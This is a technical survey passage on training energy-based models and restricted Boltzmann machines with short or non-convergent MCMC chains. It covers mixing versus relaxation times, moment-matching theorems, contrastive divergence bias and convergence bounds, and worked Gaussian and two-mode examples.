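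Mixing, relaxation and autocorrelation times can differ greatly. In the Boltzmann machine without couplings, the relaxation time is 784 steps and the mixing time is about 3,000. In the two-state chain, the relaxation time is 1,000 steps and the mixing time is 693, while the autocorrelation time is 1,999 under a common definition that sums the correlations at all time differences in both directions. A measured autocorrelation time can also be far too short if the chosen quantity does not distinguish the modes. Below, mixing time means only $t_{\text{mix}}$, the number of steps needed to come within a total variation distance of 1/4 of equilibrium from the worst start. Where a paper measured a relaxation or autocorrelation time, this report uses that name, even if the paper uses another.

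## Theorems on what training with short chains reproduces

The theorems above describe a chain that runs on a fixed model. During training, the model changes at every update, and the chain's averages after $k$ steps determine each change. Agoritsas and colleagues showed that if training converges, the model's samples after exactly $k$ steps have the same generalized moments as the data, however small $k$ is. The model's equilibrium distribution usually has different moments, and the size of the difference depends mainly on how $k$ compares with the relaxation time.

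### The k-step average and its correction

Let $g_i(x)=\partial E_\theta(x)/\partial\theta_i$, so that the generalized moments are the averages of the functions $g_i$. Every chain starts from a distribution $\mu$ and runs $k$ steps. By the expansion in eigenvectors, the average of $g_i$ over the final states is

$$\langle g_i\rangle_{k,\mu}=\langle g_i\rangle_\theta+\Lambda_i(k,\mu),\qquad \Lambda_i(k,\mu)=\sum_{j\ge2}a_j(\mu)\,\lambda_j^{\,k}\,\langle g_i f_j\rangle_\theta ,$$

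where $\langle\cdot\rangle_\theta$ is an average under the model's equilibrium distribution and $a_j(\mu)$ is the average of the eigenvector $f_j$ under the starting distribution. The correction $\Lambda_i$ is large if the start overlaps a slow eigenvector and the moment overlaps the same one. It vanishes once $k$ is many times the relaxation time, which Agoritsas and colleagues call the mixing time.

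Training with $k$-step chains follows the gradient formula with $\langle g_i\rangle_{k,\mu}$ in place of the model average. Each parameter therefore moves in proportion to

$$\langle g_i\rangle_\theta-\langle g_i\rangle_{\text{data}}+\Lambda_i(k,\mu).$$

The first two terms are the true gradient. The third is an error that depends on the model, where the chain starts, and $k$. Hnybida and Verret (2025), in *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models*, define the bias of approximate training by the same difference, the average of the energy's gradient over the samples minus its average under the model.

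Training stops when the whole expression is zero for every parameter. At such a fixed point $\theta^*$,

$$\langle g_i\rangle_{\text{data}}=\langle g_i\rangle_{\theta^*}+\Lambda_i(k,\mu).$$

Exact training would make the equilibrium moments equal to the data's. With short chains, they must differ from the data's moments by exactly the correction, because the update depends only on the sum of the equilibrium moments and the correction. The fixed point also depends on $\mu$ and $k$, so training the same model on the same data with different chain lengths will generally give different parameters, even with unlimited data and computing time.

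### Repeating the training process

Theorem 3.1 of Agoritsas and colleagues concerns training with irreducible, reversible chains that have not converged. If training reaches a fixed point, samples from the trained model reproduce the generalized moments of the training set, provided they are generated with the same update rule, starting distribution and number of steps as in training.

The proof takes one line. The fixed-point equation says that the $k$-step averages equal the data averages, and running the same process again gives the same $k$-step averages. The theorem is thus close to a restatement of what it means for the updates to stop. More of the content lies in what happens when someone samples the trained model differently. With $k'$ steps from a starting distribution $\nu$, the moments are

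$$\langle g_i\rangle_{k',\nu}=\langle g_i\rangle_{\text{data}}+\Lambda_i(k',\nu)-\Lambda_i(k,\mu).$$

If $k'=k$ and $\nu=\mu$, the two corrections cancel. As $k'$ goes to infinity, the first correction vanishes and the second remains, so a long sampling run converges to the wrong moments. The remaining error is small only if the training chains were much longer than the trained model's relaxation time.

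The sampler also matters, because the eigenvalues are those of its update rule. Replacing the training sampler with a faster-mixing one, without changing the model, gives samples closer to the model's equilibrium distribution and therefore usually further from the data.

### Two modes with the wrong weights

Suppose the data fall into two clusters, with 70% in cluster A and 30% in cluster B, and the model has one mode for each. Half the chains start in each mode, and a single bias controls the modes' relative weights. To isolate the effect of the weights, we hold the second eigenvalue at 0.999, so the relaxation time is always 1,000 steps.

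If $w$ is the equilibrium weight of mode A, the share of chains in A after $k$ steps is $w+(0.5-w)\,0.999^k$. Training stops when this share is 0.7, which gives

$$w=0.5+\frac{0.2}{1-0.999^k}.$$

The 0.2 is the difference between the data and the start. The chain covers only a fraction $1-0.999^k$ of the distance from the start to equilibrium, so training moves the equilibrium far enough past the data that the chain ends at 70%.

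| Steps per update | Part of the way covered | Equilibrium weights of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 511 | 40.0% | 99.97 / 0.03 |
| 600 | 45.1% | 94.3 / 5.7 |
| 693 | 50.0% | 90.0 / 10.0 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 81.6 / 18.4 |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 73.1 / 26.9 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 70.1 / 29.9 |

By the usual criterion of 1/4, the symmetric version of this chain has a mixing time of 693 steps. Training with chains of that length still produces a model in which B has a third of its proper weight, an error the criterion allows. Running the chain for five relaxation times reduces the error to about 0.1 percentage points.

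For the model trained with 693 steps, the share of chains in A depends on the starting distribution, the number of sampling steps and the sampler. From a 50/50 start, 54% of the chains are in A after 100 steps, 70% after 693, 85% after 2,000 and 90% after 5,000. Although a 70/30 start matches the data, it gives 80% in A after 693 steps. If all the chains start in B, 45% are in A after 693 steps. A sampler with the same equilibrium and a second eigenvalue of 0.9 would reach 90/10 long before step 693.

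Agoritsas and colleagues word the theorem as though only the training process reproduces the data's moments, which is slightly too strong. Chains that all start in B also reach 70/30 after about 1,504 steps. With one moment to match, some other combination of start and length often happens to work, but a model with thousands of moments would need a single combination that works for all of them.

For chains shorter than 511 steps, the formula gives a weight above 100%, which is impossible, so training has no fixed point if only the bias can change. With $k=10$, for example, the share of chains in A after ten steps lies between 49.5% and 50.5% whatever the weights are, so the difference from 70% hardly shrinks and the bias keeps growing.

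A real model has other parameters, which can change the barrier between the modes. For ten steps to raise the share of chains in A from 50% to 70%, the chains must cover at least 40% of the way to equilibrium, so the second eigenvalue can be at most 0.95 and the relaxation time at most 20 steps. When crossing times grow exponentially with the barrier, cutting the relaxation time from 1,000 steps to 20 requires lowering the barrier by about 3.9 units of energy. At an eigenvalue of 0.95, A has all the weight. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives weights of about 81/19, and 0.8 gives about 72/28. These weights are more reasonable, but a lower barrier also makes the configurations between the modes more probable at equilibrium, and the data may contain none of them.

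The number of steps needed depends on how far the data are from where the chain starts. When the second eigenvalue is 0.999, a fixed point requires 224 steps if the data are split 60/40 and 3,911 if they are split 99/1.

### Stopping before the fixed point

Most training runs end before the gradient reaches zero. Theorem 3.2 covers a model whose $k$-step gradient is a nonzero vector $\varepsilon$. By definition, $\varepsilon$ is the difference between the data's moments and those of samples from the training process. Agoritsas and colleagues add that, if $\varepsilon$ is small enough, each moment has some other sampling time $k^\dagger$ at which its error is zero. These times approach $k$ as training approaches the fixed point.

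Suppose the two-mode model is trained with 693 steps per update and its weights start equal. When A's weight reaches 70%, the equilibrium distribution matches the data exactly, but only 60% of the chains are in A after 693 steps, so training continues to raise the weight. At a weight of 80%, 65% of the chains are in A after 693 steps, and 70% are there after about 1,098. Reaching 70% takes 847 steps at a weight of 85% and 719 at 89%. If A's weight is below 70%, no number of steps is enough, because the share of chains in A starts at 50% and never exceeds A's equilibrium weight.

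Stopping early can therefore give a model with a more accurate equilibrium distribution than training to the end, but the updates don't show when to stop. As training continues past the point where the equilibrium distribution is exact, the $k$-step error falls steadily from 10 percentage points to zero, while the equilibrium error grows from zero to 20 points.

For a model with several moments, the times $k^\dagger$ generally differ between moments before convergence. When they do, no single number of steps can remove all the errors. Because steps are discrete, the ideal time may also fall between two integers, and the rounding matters much more at 3 steps than at 1,098.

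### The earlier moment-matching argument

In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp and colleagues had already explained, without using eigenvalues, why short chains from noise can work. They keep the sampler rather than the energy, so the model they fit is $q_\theta$, the distribution of the chains after $K$ steps. They describe the scheme as learning "a wrong sampler of a wrong model".

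The analysis starts with energies that are linear in the parameters, $E_\theta(x)=-\sum_i\theta_i h_i(x)$, where the features $h_i$ are fixed functions. The generalized moments are then the averages of the features, up to a sign. When training converges, the feature averages under $q_\theta$ equal those over the data. This is the method of moments, a legitimate way to estimate parameters whether or not $q_\theta$ is close to any equilibrium distribution.

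Many distributions have the same feature averages as the data. The maximum-likelihood model $p_{\text{ML}}$ is one of them and so is the short-run distribution $\hat q$, but the equilibrium distribution $\hat p$ of the short-run model's energy usually is not. Nijkamp and colleagues compare the three by relative entropy, written $\mathrm{KL}(q\,|\,p)$ for $q$ relative to $p$. If the features have the same averages under $q$ and $q'$, the average of $\log p_\theta$ is also the same under both, because $\log p_\theta$ is a sum of features plus a constant. This makes two exact identities possible:

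$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,|\,p_{\text{ML}})=H(p_{\text{ML}})-H(\hat q),$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,|\,\hat p)=\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,|\,p_{\text{ML}})+\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{ML}}\,|\,\hat p),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log$ probability.

By the first identity, the distance from the short-run distribution to the maximum-likelihood model equals the amount by which the short-run distribution's entropy is lower. Nijkamp and colleagues conclude that short chains should start from the uniform distribution, which has the highest entropy. The second identity splits the distance between the chains and the equilibrium they cannot reach into two parts, neither of which is negative. So if the chains get close to that equilibrium, both the short-run distribution and the equilibrium must be close to the maximum-likelihood model.

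With two states and one moment, only one distribution matches the data, so $\hat q$ and $p_{\text{ML}}$ are both 70/30 and their relative entropy is zero. In the model trained with 693 steps per update, $\hat p$ is 90/10, and the last term accounts for the whole distance of 0.154. With 1,000 steps per update, the distance is 0.040.

Nijkamp and colleagues use the second identity to argue for the largest $K$ that the compute budget allows, since the relative entropy between the chains and a fixed equilibrium never increases with more steps. But the trained parameters change with $K$, so this result for fixed parameters does not by itself prove that more steps give a better trained model, although they do in the two-mode example.

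The argument also extends to neural-network energies, where the features depend on the parameters. The method of moments still applies, and if the data came from $q_\theta$ for some $\theta$, the estimates would concentrate around that $\theta$ as the dataset grew. They would be noisier than the best possible estimates, because the most efficient moments are the derivatives of $\log q_\theta$, while training uses those of $\log p_\theta$.

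Theorem 3.1 has the same core as this argument. Agoritsas and colleagues add the explicit correction, and with it the results for other sampling times and unfinished training. They also relate the size of the error to the relaxation time, which does not appear in the moment-matching argument.

### A Gaussian model with every step worked out

Agoritsas and colleagues solve the case in which the energy is quadratic, $E(x)=\tfrac12\sum_{ij}x_iJ_{ij}x_j$, and the sampler is Langevin dynamics in continuous time. Along each principal axis of the coupling matrix $J$ the problem reduces to a single variable with energy $\tfrac12Jx^2$, whose equilibrium distribution is a Gaussian with variance $1/J$. If the chains start with mean zero and variance $s$, their variance after a time $k$ is

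$$s\,e^{-2Jk}+\frac1J\left(1-e^{-2Jk}\right).$$

The chains forget the starting variance at the rate $2J$ and approach $1/J$. Training changes $J$ until this expression equals the data variance $c$, so the fixed point satisfies

$$c-s\,e^{-2Jk}=\frac1J\left(1-e^{-2Jk}\right).$$

As $k$ goes to infinity this gives $J=1/c$, the correct answer.

Here $k$ is a length of time rather than a number of steps. With a step size of 0.01, a time of 2 is 200 Langevin steps.

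For data with variance 4, the correct $J$ is 0.25. If the chains start with variance 1, solving the fixed-point equation numerically for different chain lengths gives the following models.

| Chain length $k$ | Trained $J$ | Equilibrium variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none above zero | none |
| 1.6 | 0.025 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 0.096 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 0.181 | 5.53 |
| 4 | 0.215 | 4.66 |
| 8 | 0.246 | 4.06 |
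| unlimited | 0.250 | 4 |

All the models in the table with a positive $J$ produce samples of variance 4 when the chains start with variance 1 and run for the training time. With $k=2$, the variance is 2.6 after a time of 1, 6.0 after a time of 4, and 9.0 after a time of 10.

Theorem 4.1 gives the shortest usable chain. A positive solution exists only if

$$k>\frac{c-s}{2},$$

which is 1.5 here. This has a simple explanation. If the energy is completely flat, the chains only diffuse and their variance after a time $k$ is $s+2k$. A positive $J$ pulls them back towards the centre and makes the variance smaller. At $k=1$ the variance therefore cannot exceed 3, and no valid model can bring it up to 4.

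Agoritsas and colleagues say that training diverges in this case. The parameter can stay finite, however, because the fixed-point equation has a negative solution, $J\approx-0.209$. The energy is then an upside-down parabola, which pushes the chains outwards. Their variance is 4 after a time of 1 and about 370 after a time of 10. There is no equilibrium distribution, because $e^{-E(x)}$ grows without limit and $Z$ is infinite.

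Short training chains also make the model slower to sample. The relaxation time of this process is $1/J$, which equals the equilibrium variance. It is 4 for the correct model, 10.4 for the model trained with $k=2$ and about 40 for the one trained with $k=1.6$. Estimating the relaxation time from a model trained with short chains would therefore overstate how long the chains need to be to train a correct model.

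This slowing occurs only when the chains start narrower than the data. If they start with variance 9 instead, training with $k=2$ gives $J\approx0.382$, so the equilibrium variance is 2.62, below the data's, and the relaxation time is 2.62 rather than 4. Short chains need a steeper energy than the correct one to contract to the data's variance, and a flatter one to spread out to it. If the chains start with variance 4, the correction is zero from the beginning, and the fixed point is the correct model for every $k$.

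Training with shorter chains also takes more updates. Near the fixed point, the remaining error in $J$ shrinks exponentially with training time, at a rate found by linearizing the training equation. With data variance 4 and start variance 1, the rate at $k=2$ is 56% of the rate with exact averages, so removing a given share of the error takes about 1.8 times as many updates of the same size. At $k=8$ it takes only 5% more. Agoritsas and colleagues conclude that the $k$ requiring the least computation is a compromise between short chains and few updates. In this example, short chains are better if computation is the only concern, because a chain of length 2 takes a quarter as much computation as one of length 8.

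With more than one variable, the principal axes of $J$ also have to line up with those of the data. Agoritsas and colleagues derive equations for two variables, whose unknowns are the two eigenvalues of $J$ and the angle between the two sets of axes. If the starting values along the axes are uncorrelated, as they are for pure noise, the axes line up exactly even with short chains. If the starting values are correlated, part of the correlation remains after $k$ steps and training ends with the axes at an angle, so the model gets the directions of variation wrong as well as the variances.

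### Means and weak couplings

A model that learns only a mean behaves differently. Hnybida and Verret use the energy $\tfrac12(x-\theta)^2$, a spring centred at $\theta$, as their example, though they study persistent chains. For chains that restart at every update with mean $u_0$, Langevin dynamics moves the mean a fraction $1-e^{-k}$ of the way from $u_0$ to $\theta$. If the data have mean $m$, the fixed point is

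$$\theta=u_0+\frac{m-u_0}{1-e^{-k}},$$

the same formula as for the two modes. A centre can be anywhere on the line, however, whereas a weight cannot exceed 100%. So there is a solution for every $k$. With $u_0=0$ and $m=1$, the centre is at 1.58 for $k=1$ and at 10.5 for $k=0.1$.

At the start of the chain, the slope of this energy is 1.58 for $k=1$ and 10.5 for $k=0.1$. The energy must be steeper to move shorter chains the same distance. Nijkamp and colleagues saw the same trend in neural-network energies trained on images, where the average slope along the chains fell from 7.78 with 5 steps to 0.49 with 100.

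Boltzmann machines with weak couplings follow the Gaussian equations closely. Agoritsas and colleagues consider variables equal to $+1$ or $-1$, with couplings inversely proportional to the number of variables, and keep only the leading term of the sampler's response to the couplings. In this approximation, the variance along a principal axis with coupling eigenvalue $J$ relaxes towards $1/(1-J)$ at the rate $2(1-J)$. This is the Gaussian result with $1-J$ in place of $J$, because a larger eigenvalue here means stronger attraction.

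The numbers above therefore apply here too. If the data have variance 4 along one axis and the chains start from independent coin flips, the correct coupling eigenvalue is 0.75, and training with $k=2$ gives about 0.90. The approximation holds only for eigenvalues below 1 and gets less accurate near 1, so short chains push the trained couplings towards values where it stops being reliable.

### What the theorems assume

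Both theorems and the moment-matching argument assume that training has reached a fixed point, and none of them shows that it does. Nijkamp and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. They add random noise to the training images partly because, for small $K$, the equation may have no solution without it. The two-mode chain suggests why this smoothing can help, since a chain needs fewer steps to reach data closer to its starting distribution.

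When a model with a linear energy is trained exactly, every local maximum of the likelihood is a global one. This guarantee does not carry over to short chains, because their updates no longer follow the gradient of the likelihood. Even in the two-mode example, the solution is not unique once the barrier can change. For $k=10$, each value of the second eigenvalue below 0.95 has a matching weight, and the resulting models all give the same share of samples in each mode. Which of them training ends at depends on other moments.

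Training matches only the generalized moments. For a Boltzmann machine without hidden units, these are the means and pairwise correlations for every $k$. For an RBM or a neural network, they depend on the trained parameters, so two networks trained with different $k$ match the data on different sets of functions. The theorems do not establish which set is more useful, and they do not guarantee that the images look realistic, except to the extent that the moments capture realism.

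For statistics that are not functions of the moments, short chains can do better or worse than equilibrium training. Agoritsas and colleagues explain that the error then comes from both the short sampling and the limits of the model family, and that these two errors may cancel or add up. The Gaussian model can show both outcomes. Suppose the data have variance 4, and half of the chains start at $+3$ and half at $-3$, which gives a starting variance of 9. After training with $k=2$, the samples have variance 4, as they must, but their distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians centred at about $\pm1.4$. The average of $x^4$ is 40.4, while the correct Gaussian model gives 48. If the data came from a single Gaussian, the equilibrium-trained model would be exactly right and the short-chain samples wrong. If the data were in two clumps around $\pm1.4$, the short-chain samples would match them almost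 perfectly, and no Gaussian equilibrium distribution could. In their numerical tests, Agoritsas and colleagues also found good agreement on some statistics that the theorem does not cover, but this need not hold for other models and datasets.

In the clumped case, the short-chain sampler is the better generator only because its starting distribution happens to have the same two clumps. The energy function contributes only the variance to the match, and its parameters would mislead anyone who read them as a description of the data.

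This matters most to people who want to interpret the model. Béreux and colleagues describe a "sharp separation" between the equilibrium distribution of such models and the distribution of the dataset, and they argue that extracting meaningful information from an RBM requires chains that mix during training. Agoritsas and colleagues advise caution for the same reason, although in their Ising test the couplings learned with chains as short as two steps still carried useful information. *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models* (2019) reports that every learned neural-network energy in the study gave unrealistic images when the sampler ran much longer than in training, and concludes that a model trained without convergence is not an approximate density of the data.

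Theorem 3.1 assumes reversibility, which gives the correction its simple form as a sum of decaying terms, but the matching of moments follows from the fixed point alone. Nijkamp and colleagues remark that their argument does not need the energy-based model to be the chain's equilibrium distribution. For continuous variables, Agoritsas and colleagues write the correction as a sum over a list of eigenfunctions. Some chains on continuous spaces have no such list, but their $k$-step averages still match at a fixed point. *Generative modeling through internal high-dimensional chaotic activity* (2024) goes further and generates data with dynamics driven by a network's own chaotic activity.

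The exact results cover few models. In *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) list Gaussian and mean-field models as the cases with analytical results for chains that restart at every update, and describe the regimes of such training as poorly understood. Both models have a single mode in the range where the solutions hold. The two-mode chain has two modes, but only because its second eigenvalue was fixed by hand. In a real model, the barrier and the weights change together during training.

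## Theorems on chains started at the data or carried over between updates

When chains start from noise, the correction left at the end of training depends on the noise. If they start at the data, the correction vanishes for every $k$ once the model's equilibrium distribution equals the data distribution, because the chains are then at equilibrium from step 0. Contrastive divergence (CD) relies on this. Persistent contrastive divergence (PCD) does not start its chains from a fixed distribution, so its accuracy depends on how fast the parameters change.

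### Why one step might be enough

Write $p_0$ for the data distribution, $p_1$ for the distribution after one sampling step from the data, and $p_\infty$ for the model's equilibrium distribution. Hinton proposed to minimize

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\,|\,p_\infty)-\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,|\,p_\infty).$$

A step of the chain never increases the relative entropy to equilibrium, so the value before the step minus the value after it is never negative. If every move has nonzero probability, this difference is zero only when the step leaves the data distribution unchanged. In that case the model matches the data distribution exactly. Training then amounts to reducing the chain's tendency to move away from the data.

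A second argument for short runs is that they make the gradient estimate less noisy. Equilibrium samples come from all over the model's distribution, and their variance can obscure the gradient. A one-step sample stays close to the data point it started from, so much of the noise cancels in the difference between the two, as with matched pairs in a clinical trial. Hinton also expected real data to lie near a smooth, low-dimensional surface, where short runs from the data would be enough to give the energy the right shape.

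Hinton saw a danger that the model might give high probability to distant regions that contain no data, though he thought this unlikely if the energy is smooth. He also saw that the objective can be small merely because the chain hardly moves, even if the model is very wrong. His remedy for this was weight decay, which shrinks the weights and keeps the chain moving.

### What the update leaves out

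The distribution $p_1$ depends on the parameters, so the exact gradient of Hinton's objective has three terms: the average over the data, the average over the one-step samples, and the effect of the parameters on $p_1$. The CD update drops the third because it is hard to compute.

A Boltzmann machine with two units, one coupling $w$ and no biases shows the consequences. Suppose both units are on in half of the data and both off in the other half. The model gives "both on" the probability $e^w/(3+e^w)$, so maximum likelihood gives $w=\ln 3\approx1.10$. One CD step redraws the first unit given the second, then the second given the first. Started from the data, this step gives "both on" the probability $\sigma(w)\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac12\sigma(w)\right)$, and CD stops changing $w$ when this probability equals 1/2.

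| Training rule | Final $w$ | Equilibrium probability of "both on" |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.10 | 50.0% |
| Exact minimum of Hinton's objective | 1.17 | 51.7% |
| CD-1 update | 1.27 | 54.3% |
| CD-2 update | 1.11 | 50.2% |

Dropping the third term more than doubles the error here. Running the chain for a second step removes almost all of it, because each step reduces deviations from equilibrium by a factor of about 16.

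Hinton checked the approximation on 100,000 RBMs with random weights, eight visible units and four hidden units, which were small enough that he could compute every average exactly. A CD-1 update almost always improved his objective. In a separate set of 1,000 such networks, it lowered the likelihood of the data in only two.

### How large the bias is

MacKay (2001), in *Failures of the one-step learning algorithm*, gave the first examples in which CD converges to the wrong answer. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton, in *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, noted that those examples used unusual samplers and showed that the problem also affects ordinary Gibbs sampling.

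One can fix the weights and ask which data distributions would make training stop there. Maximum likelihood stops if the data's moments equal the model's. CD-1 stops if the data's moments equal the moments after one step of the chain from the data. Both are linear conditions on the data probabilities, but the second involves the transition matrix, so different sets of distributions generally satisfy them. For the machine with two units and one coupling, the two rules agree only on three planes in the three-dimensional space of data distributions. CD is therefore biased for almost every data distribution. It is unbiased if the model can reproduce the data distribution exactly, which is rarely possible with real data.

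The measured bias was usually small. For 10,000 random data distributions on two units, the relative entropy between the CD-1 and maximum-likelihood solutions was almost always below 5% of the error that maximum likelihood made. Results for up to ten units were similar. For an RBM with six visible and four hidden units, the two rules had 27 and 28 known optima, mostly in close pairs, and the choice of initial weights mattered much more than the choice of rule. On 3 by 3 patches of handwritten digits, CD followed by a short run of exact training reached the same error as exact training alone with about a tenth of the estimated computation.

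The bias was largest for distributions that give many configurations almost no probability, as distributions of real data do. These models were also tiny. One Gibbs step in a small model with moderate weights removes most of the distance to equilibrium, so the measurements are weak evidence about models whose relaxation time is hundreds of steps.

### An update that is the gradient of no function

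If an update is the gradient of some function, the derivative of its $i$th component with respect to $\theta_j$ must equal the derivative of its $j$th component with respect to $\theta_i$. CD-1 violates this condition even in the RBM with one visible and one hidden unit. With a weight of 2, zero biases, and data in which the visible unit is always on, the derivative of the visible bias's update with respect to the hidden bias is $-0.040$, while the derivative of the hidden bias's update with respect to the visible bias is $-0.047$.

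In *On the Convergence Properties of Contrastive Divergence*, Sutskever and Tieleman (2010) proved that the CD-1 update for RBMs is not the gradient of any function. They also constructed an artificial regularization term that makes training cycle forever. For a large class of more ordinary regularizers, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists, but not that training reaches one.

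Yuille's earlier paper, *The Convergence of Contrastive Divergences*, treats CD as a stochastic approximation algorithm, a noisy search for the point where an average is zero, and derives conditions under which it converges to the optimum with probability 1. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton found Yuille's condition for the absence of bias hard to apply in practice. Fellows's *Why (and When and How) Contrastive Divergence Works* (2014) instead justifies CD's fixed-point equations as a variational approximation.

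### Bounds on the bias

*Justifying and Generalizing Contrastive Divergence* (Bengio and Delalleau, 2009) splits the exact likelihood gradient into the expected CD-$k$ update and a remainder, the bias, which is the average of $\partial\log p_\theta(x_k)/\partial\theta$ over the chain's state $x_k$ after $k$ steps. The bias goes to zero as $k$ grows because the distribution of $x_k$ approaches the model's distribution, under which this derivative averages to zero.

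The bound on the remainder comes from the smallest value that any unit's conditional probability can take. If no unit's total input exceeds $a$ in absolute value, each new value of a unit has probability at least $\sigma(-a)$. In an RBM with $n$ units in total, the bias is then at most a constant times $\left(1-(2\sigma(-a))^n\right)^k$.

Fischer and Igel, in *Bounding the bias of contrastive divergence learning*, derived a bound that also includes the distance between the data and the model. Let $\Delta$ be the largest change in energy that flipping one unit can cause, and $d_0$ the total variation distance between the data distribution and the model. Then the error in each component of the gradient is at most

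$$d_0\left(1-e^{-n\Delta}\right)^k .$$

Each conditional probability is at least $\tfrac12e^{-\Delta}$, so from any starting point, one step reaches each of the $2^n$ configurations with probability at least $2^{-n}e^{-n\Delta}$. The distributions of two chains with different starts therefore overlap by at least $e^{-n\Delta}$ after one step, and each step multiplies the distance between the distributions by at most $1-e^{-n\Delta}$.

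Suppose an RBM has ten visible and ten hidden units, each visible unit is connected only to its own hidden unit with weight 4, and every bias is $-2$. Then $n=20$ and $\Delta=2$, and the bound takes about $10^{18}$ steps to fall to a hundredth of its initial value. The RBM consists of ten independent pairs, each with a second eigenvalue of 0.58, so the actual error in every component of the gradient falls to a hundredth of its initial value in nine steps.

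The bound is so loose because it uses only the chance that a single step makes the whole state independent of the previous one. That chance shrinks exponentially with the number of units, even if each unit quickly becomes independent of its own past values. With 784 visible and 500 hidden units and $\Delta=1$, this chance is about $10^{-558}$. The bound correctly shows that short chains, large weights and a model far from the data make the bias worse, but it is no help in choosing $k$.

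Fischer and Igel found in *Training RBMs Based on the Signs of the CD Approximation* that the bias of CD could make training diverge even with resilient backpropagation, an optimizer that uses only the signs of the CD update. Some researchers had hoped that these signs would be right even when the sizes were wrong.

### Convergence when the data come from the model

The positive theorems assume an exponential family, in which the energy is linear in the parameters. This includes Boltzmann machines without hidden units but generally excludes RBMs and neural-network energies. The theorems also assume that the data are independent samples from a model in the family, with true parameters $\theta^*$. The CD bias then shrinks along with the error in the parameters.

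The proofs compare two forces. The log-likelihood is curved, so the exact gradient pulls the parameters towards $\theta^*$ with a strength of at least $\mu\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|$, where $\mu$ is the smallest curvature. The error from short chains is at most $\alpha^k\sigma C\,\|\theta-\theta^*\|$. Here $\alpha$ is the factor by which a step shrinks departures from equilibrium, $\sigma$ measures how much the statistics fluctuate, and $C$ measures how fast the distribution changes with the parameters. The pull wins if

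$$k>\frac{\log(\sigma C/\mu)}{\log(1/\alpha)} .$$

*Convergence of Contrastive Divergence Algorithm in Exponential Family* (2016) proved the first such result, for CD with a constant learning rate and the whole dataset used at every update. With probability approaching 1 as the number $n$ of data points grows, the average of the parameters over training ends within a constant times $n^{-1/3}$ of the truth. The main mixing assumption is that the spectral gap, taken over all statistics, stays above one fixed positive value at every allowed parameter setting. The companion paper *Convergence of Contrastive Divergence with Annealed Learning Rate in Exponential Family* (2016) obtained the same rate with a decreasing learning rate.

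Maximum likelihood has a smaller error, proportional to $n^{-1/2}$. For 10,000 data points, $n^{-1/3}$ is 0.046 and $n^{-1/2}$ is 0.01. Glaser, Huang and Gretton (2025) proved in *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* that CD reaches the $n^{-1/2}$ rate if it sees each data point once, the learning rate falls as $1/t$ from a large enough initial value, and $k$ exceeds the threshold above. If training also averages the parameters over all updates and $k$ grows slowly with $n$, the mean squared error is asymptotically at most four times the Cramér-Rao bound, the minimum for any unbiased estimator. Longer chains alone would not remove the factor of four, since each update still uses one noisy sample to estimate the model average.

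Reusing the data weakens the guarantee, because the parameters then depend on the points where the chains start. With thin-tailed statistics, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$ times $\sqrt{\log n}$. Under weaker assumptions about the tails, the proven rate can be as slow as $n^{-3/20}$ for a single parameter.

If the data in the two-mode chain are split 70/30, the second eigenvalue is always 0.999, and training keeps the weight of mode A between 10% and 90%, the formula requires about 1,300 steps. With a million data points, the averaged version requires about 2,800 if the learning rate decreases as $t^{-0.6}$. Yet here CD has the right fixed point even for $k=1$. After $k$ steps, the share of chains in A differs from the data's share by exactly $1-0.999^k$ times the gap between the model's share and the data's, so the update always has the right sign. With ten steps the update is only 1% of the exact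 gradient, and correcting the weights takes about a hundred times as many updates. The theorem requires a longer chain because it must also hold for models with many parameters, where errors can point the update the wrong way.

Glaser and colleagues replace the gap for all statistics with a condition on only the energy's own statistics and their pairwise products. This is a weaker requirement in principle, but their definition of $\alpha$ compares a statistic's size before and after a single step. A statistic with half of its variance on an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.999 and half on one with eigenvalue 0.5 shrinks to 79% of its size after one step. After ten steps it is still at 70%, far above the 9% given by $0.79^{10}$. To guarantee shrinkage by $\alpha^k$ after $k$ steps, the condition has to hold at every step, so in practice $\alpha$ must account for the slowest eigenvector that the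 statistics overlap.

These theorems don't justify $k=1$ or $k=10$ for a slowly mixing model. Glaser and colleagues place their results in the "long-run" regime and warn that several modes can push $\alpha$ close to 1. The theorems also don't cover data from outside the model family. In the machine with two units, half of the data have both units on and half have both off, which no value of $w$ can reproduce. However much data it gets, CD-1 converges to a model that has both units on with probability 54.3% instead of 50%.

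### Data as starting points for a sampler

Slow chains can be useful long before they mix if they start at samples from the right distribution. If $N$ chains start at $N$ independent samples from equilibrium, their average overlap with each slow eigenvector is a random number of order $1/\sqrt N$. The initial samples give the modes roughly the right weights, so the chains only have to mix within each mode.

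*Efficiently learning and sampling multimodal distributions with data-based initialization* (2024) proves a theorem about chains started at the data. If a distribution has $M$ modes, a chain may have $M-1$ very slow eigenvectors besides the constant one. The theorem requires a gap only between 1 and the $(M+1)$th eigenvalue. Starting from about $M/\varepsilon^2$ samples (up to logarithmic factors), the chain gets within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium in a time set by this gap. The result still holds if the sampler makes small errors. The paper combines it with pseudolikelihood, a way of training Boltzmann machines without chains, to prove that a class of these models can be learned efficiently from samples.

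For the chain with two equally probable modes and a fast detail, the relevant gap is 0.5 rather than 0.001. With 400 starting samples, the share in each mode is typically off by 2.5 percentage points. Ten steps are enough to randomize the detail, although the chain's mixing time is 693 steps.

The theorem needs chains that start at samples of the model, but CD starts its chains at samples of the data. Suppose that 70% of the data are in mode A but the model gives A 90% of the weight. After ten steps, 70.2% of the chains are in A, which is so close to the data's 70% that CD gets almost no signal to correct the model's weights. If the model also has a mode where there are no data, chains from the data almost never reach it, so CD has no way to remove it. This is Hinton's first danger, and a high barrier around the false mode makes it worse.

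### Parameters that move slowly compared with the chains

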